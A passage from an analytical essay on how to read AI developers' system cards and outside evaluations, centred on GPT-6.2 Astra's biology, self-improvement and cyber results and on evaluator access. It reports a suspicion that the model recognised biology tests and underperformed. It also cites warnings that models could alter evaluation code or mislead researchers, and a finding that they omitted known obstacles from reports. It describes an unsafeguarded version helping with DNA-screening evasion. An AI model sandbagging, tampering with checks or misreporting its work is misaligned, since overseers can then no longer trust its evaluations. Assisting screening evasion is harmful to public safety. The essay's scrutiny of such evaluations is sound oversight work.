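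|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% | 85.0% |

Astra's lower score understated what these weights can do by at least 15 points, and its higher score overstated it by about five. If Rosalind's other answers matched Astra's, the scores imply that Rosalind answered about 12 questions Astra had refused and got nine right. That is 75%, compared with 86% on the questions Astra answered. The refused questions may have been slightly harder, but 12 are too few to be sure. Leaving out refusals would have given a fairly good estimate in this case.

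Even with far fewer refusals, Rosalind's two scores fall on either side of the pass mark. OpenAI cautiously uses the higher score and says the model passes three of its four tests for High biological capability. Readers still can't tell from this how many of the four tests a model would have to fail before OpenAI stopped treating it as High.

These reports show that a developer can publish pass marks and correct its mistakes in public. They all come from OpenAI, though, so we can't tell from them whether the whole industry has improved. OpenAI has made less progress on Stein-Perlman's main request, that companies explain what would change their minds.

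### GPT-6.2 Astra in biology

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the card, OpenAI claims that the model meets the High threshold in biology and chemistry. It didn't classify the model as Critical.

The card divides the biological evidence into tests for High, tests for Critical, and "additional informational assessments". In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that scores on the High tests fell slightly from GPT-6 Astra's, while the Critical tests showed a small net gain. Readers who looked only at those two groups would conclude that little had changed.

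In one of the informational assessments, an outside group, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a multi-week laboratory project the model could carry out in simulation. The model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without any help once it had started. Sequitur found large improvements, but *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has no indicative threshold for this test yet. OpenAI had not decided in advance what score would be worrying, so there was no agreed way for the largest reported gain to affect the conclusion. That gain may mean little for real danger, since the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility.

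OpenAI also tried two new tests of its own. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model is unlikely to have memorised these results because they are private, but 21 is a small sample. If we scored each prediction as right or wrong, a model with a true success rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately.

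Two leading experts in pandemic science then tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI sensibly kept the details secret, but the set-up was flawed. The two experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold includes an expert who uses the model to develop a new threat. Such an expert could suggest promising combinations and ask the model to work out the details. Turner describes the exercise as a pilot, and its result is much better evidence about unskilled users than about skilled ones.

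It also helps to read what a developer says about the same models elsewhere. In *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published soon after the card, OpenAI says its latest models matched or outperformed specialised biology models on most of its protein tasks. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. These results don't contradict the card, because some of the best came from an unreleased research model, specialised models helped to choose the proteins for the laboratory, and a protein that binds to a target is far from being a weapon. But they suggest that small changes on four Critical tests may not capture everything the models have gained in biological design.

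Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model recognised the biology tests and underperformed. This is a reasonable suspicion, because OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio's outside results don't fit it very well. The model improved on questions about virology and human pathogens and did worse on general molecular biology, while a model hiding dangerous knowledge would probably do the opposite. Ordinary variation could also explain small drops. OpenAI could test the suspicion by fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers.

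A reader can conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is at least roughly as capable in biology as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI already treated as High. The evaluations didn't find Critical capability under the conditions tested, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI seems to expect the model's successors to get closer, since it writes that it is beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology.

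### GPT-6.2 Astra in AI self-improvement

OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to the public that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. In its card for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said that none of them reached High.

OpenAI used five tests, which Mowshowitz lists. They measure whether the model can:

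- find out why a failed OpenAI experiment went wrong, from its code and logs;
- write a small program that runs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version;
- cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy;
- improve a trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget;
- build a machine-learning model that competes with reference solutions on competition data.

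The five tests all involve real research work, but the High threshold depends on how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers, and none of the tests measures how much faster they work with it. A model could train small networks quickly and still save its users little time, for instance because they have to check everything it does. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally. That seems right, but then readers need to see the internal evidence too.

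Comparing the two models helps readers work out what would have changed the conclusion. Astra met OpenAI's threshold and Sol didn't, so the threshold must lie somewhere between them, and their scores show roughly where. Mowshowitz reports that the models are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so general ability is a poor guide here and the decision must have depended on more specific results. He describes Astra's improvement at training small language models as a huge jump.

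A developer has less reason to exaggerate a finding that brings extra safeguards and criticism, so this claim warrants less suspicion than a claim of safety. It could still benefit OpenAI, though, since customers and investors may like a model that can do research.

Readers can accept that the model reached High in self-improvement, but it is harder to judge how far the model is from Critical. The card's table of contents lists separate sections for High and Critical tests in biology, but only High tests in self-improvement.

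A developer's own records can also be unreliable. OpenAI warns in the card that a model could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments. It also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If such models help run the next evaluations, someone has to check the results without relying on them.

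### The same model, measured from outside

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an outsider's account to set beside OpenAI's. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra.

| Evaluator | Test | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests for High biological capability | Slightly lower |
| OpenAI | Tests for Critical biological capability | Small net gain |
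| SecureBio | Virology questions | About 3 points higher, at 61% |
| SecureBio | Human pathogen questions | Modestly higher |
| SecureBio | Molecular biology and highly specialised questions | Lower |
| SecureBio | Evading DNA-order screening, without safeguards | 69.8%, down from 72.8% |
| Sequitur | Simulated laboratory project | Much higher |

Evaluators may give different accounts of a model because their tasks, elicitation or scoring differ. On virology, we can partly separate these causes because OpenAI and SecureBio both tested the older GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong, and SecureBio's score, which leaves refusals out, was about 58%. OpenAI's two published scores imply that the model refused about 7% of the questions, and leaving those out raises OpenAI's score to about 60%. The two scores then differ by only a couple of points on what appears to be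 the same test, so there is little sign that either group elicited much better performance from the model than the other.

Sequitur's result probably differs because of its tasks. A model can know no more biology than its predecessor and still be much better at a long project if it keeps track of its work and recovers from errors. But Sequitur also used its own set-up, which gave the model many resources and could also explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the older tasks in Sequitur's set-up, or Sequitur's project in a plainer one.

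Outside reports on cyber capability disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested the models on Zero Energy, a new simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 of its runs that weren't cut short by a technical fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Both reports can be right, because Zero Energy is saturated for these two models and could show only a difference in cost.

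Reports of outside tests need the same careful reading as a developer's own. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. Someone who read only Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* would learn that the model "broke in on the first try". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs when it started inside the network and without the public version's safeguards. That result is consistent with a true success rate of at least 74% on that network. The error doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol had the same extra access. AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the network in the next version of its test.

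### How much access outsiders need

How much outside evaluators can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can only send prompts and read answers, and they learn very little about the model. At the second, they have partial access to the model's workings and get substantial information. At the third, they can examine its weights and internal signals and get comprehensive information. Stating the level in a report would help readers judge how much to rely on an outside finding.

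SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good argument for going beyond the first level. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including one with the biological filters off and one with no safeguards at all. With the filters off, earlier models had refused every request in the test on evading DNA screening, but this one refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still gave methods that someone might have applied to the dangerous sequence. In the public configurations, the filters blocked every request. An evaluator with access only to those would have seen no problem, even though the model would have refused almost nothing from a user who got past the filters. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without filters.

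The work was also quick. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That was enough time to find and fix this problem, but would be far too little for a laboratory trial. The gap between the final report and the release also left little time to act on any serious late finding.

Government institutes can take on work that a small group couldn't afford. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. A public institute doesn't depend on a developer's fees, though it still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model without safeguards. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without permission, but their warnings would come too late to stop the release.

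*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes placing evaluators inside a company. They could learn things there that testing a finished model can't reveal, such as how many targets the model failed to attack, which experiments the company dropped from its report, and whether it set its pass marks before or after seeing the scores. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share its assumptions, and those who want to be invited back may soften their conclusions. The proposal's rule that a company can't remove findings just because they are unfavourable helps more with softened conclusions than with shared assumptions.

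If a developer's framework promises to test the version it releases, Illinois's yearly audits could confirm that it did. That would be useful for a system card like GPT-6.2's, where SecureBio tested several versions in three weeks. But the developer hires the auditor, so the auditor depends on the developer in some of the same ways that worry people about private evaluators.

Wider access to models without safeguards raises the risk of theft, because attackers would want to steal such a model and every organisation that can run one is another possible target. Developers can reduce this risk by having outsiders work on company systems, much as OpenAI's two pandemic experts worked in a secure environment. Also, few people know enough about virology or hacking to do this work, and they can't examine every release in depth.

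The access outsiders need therefore depends on the claim. When OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High in self-improvement, outsiders add fairly little by confirming it, because the safeguards will apply anyway. But a mistaken claim that a model is below Critical in biology could leave the public without protection. Much of the case for such a claim also depends on elicitation and unpublished details, so outsiders need the model without its safeguards, the records of failed runs, and enough time to try to prove the developer wrong.
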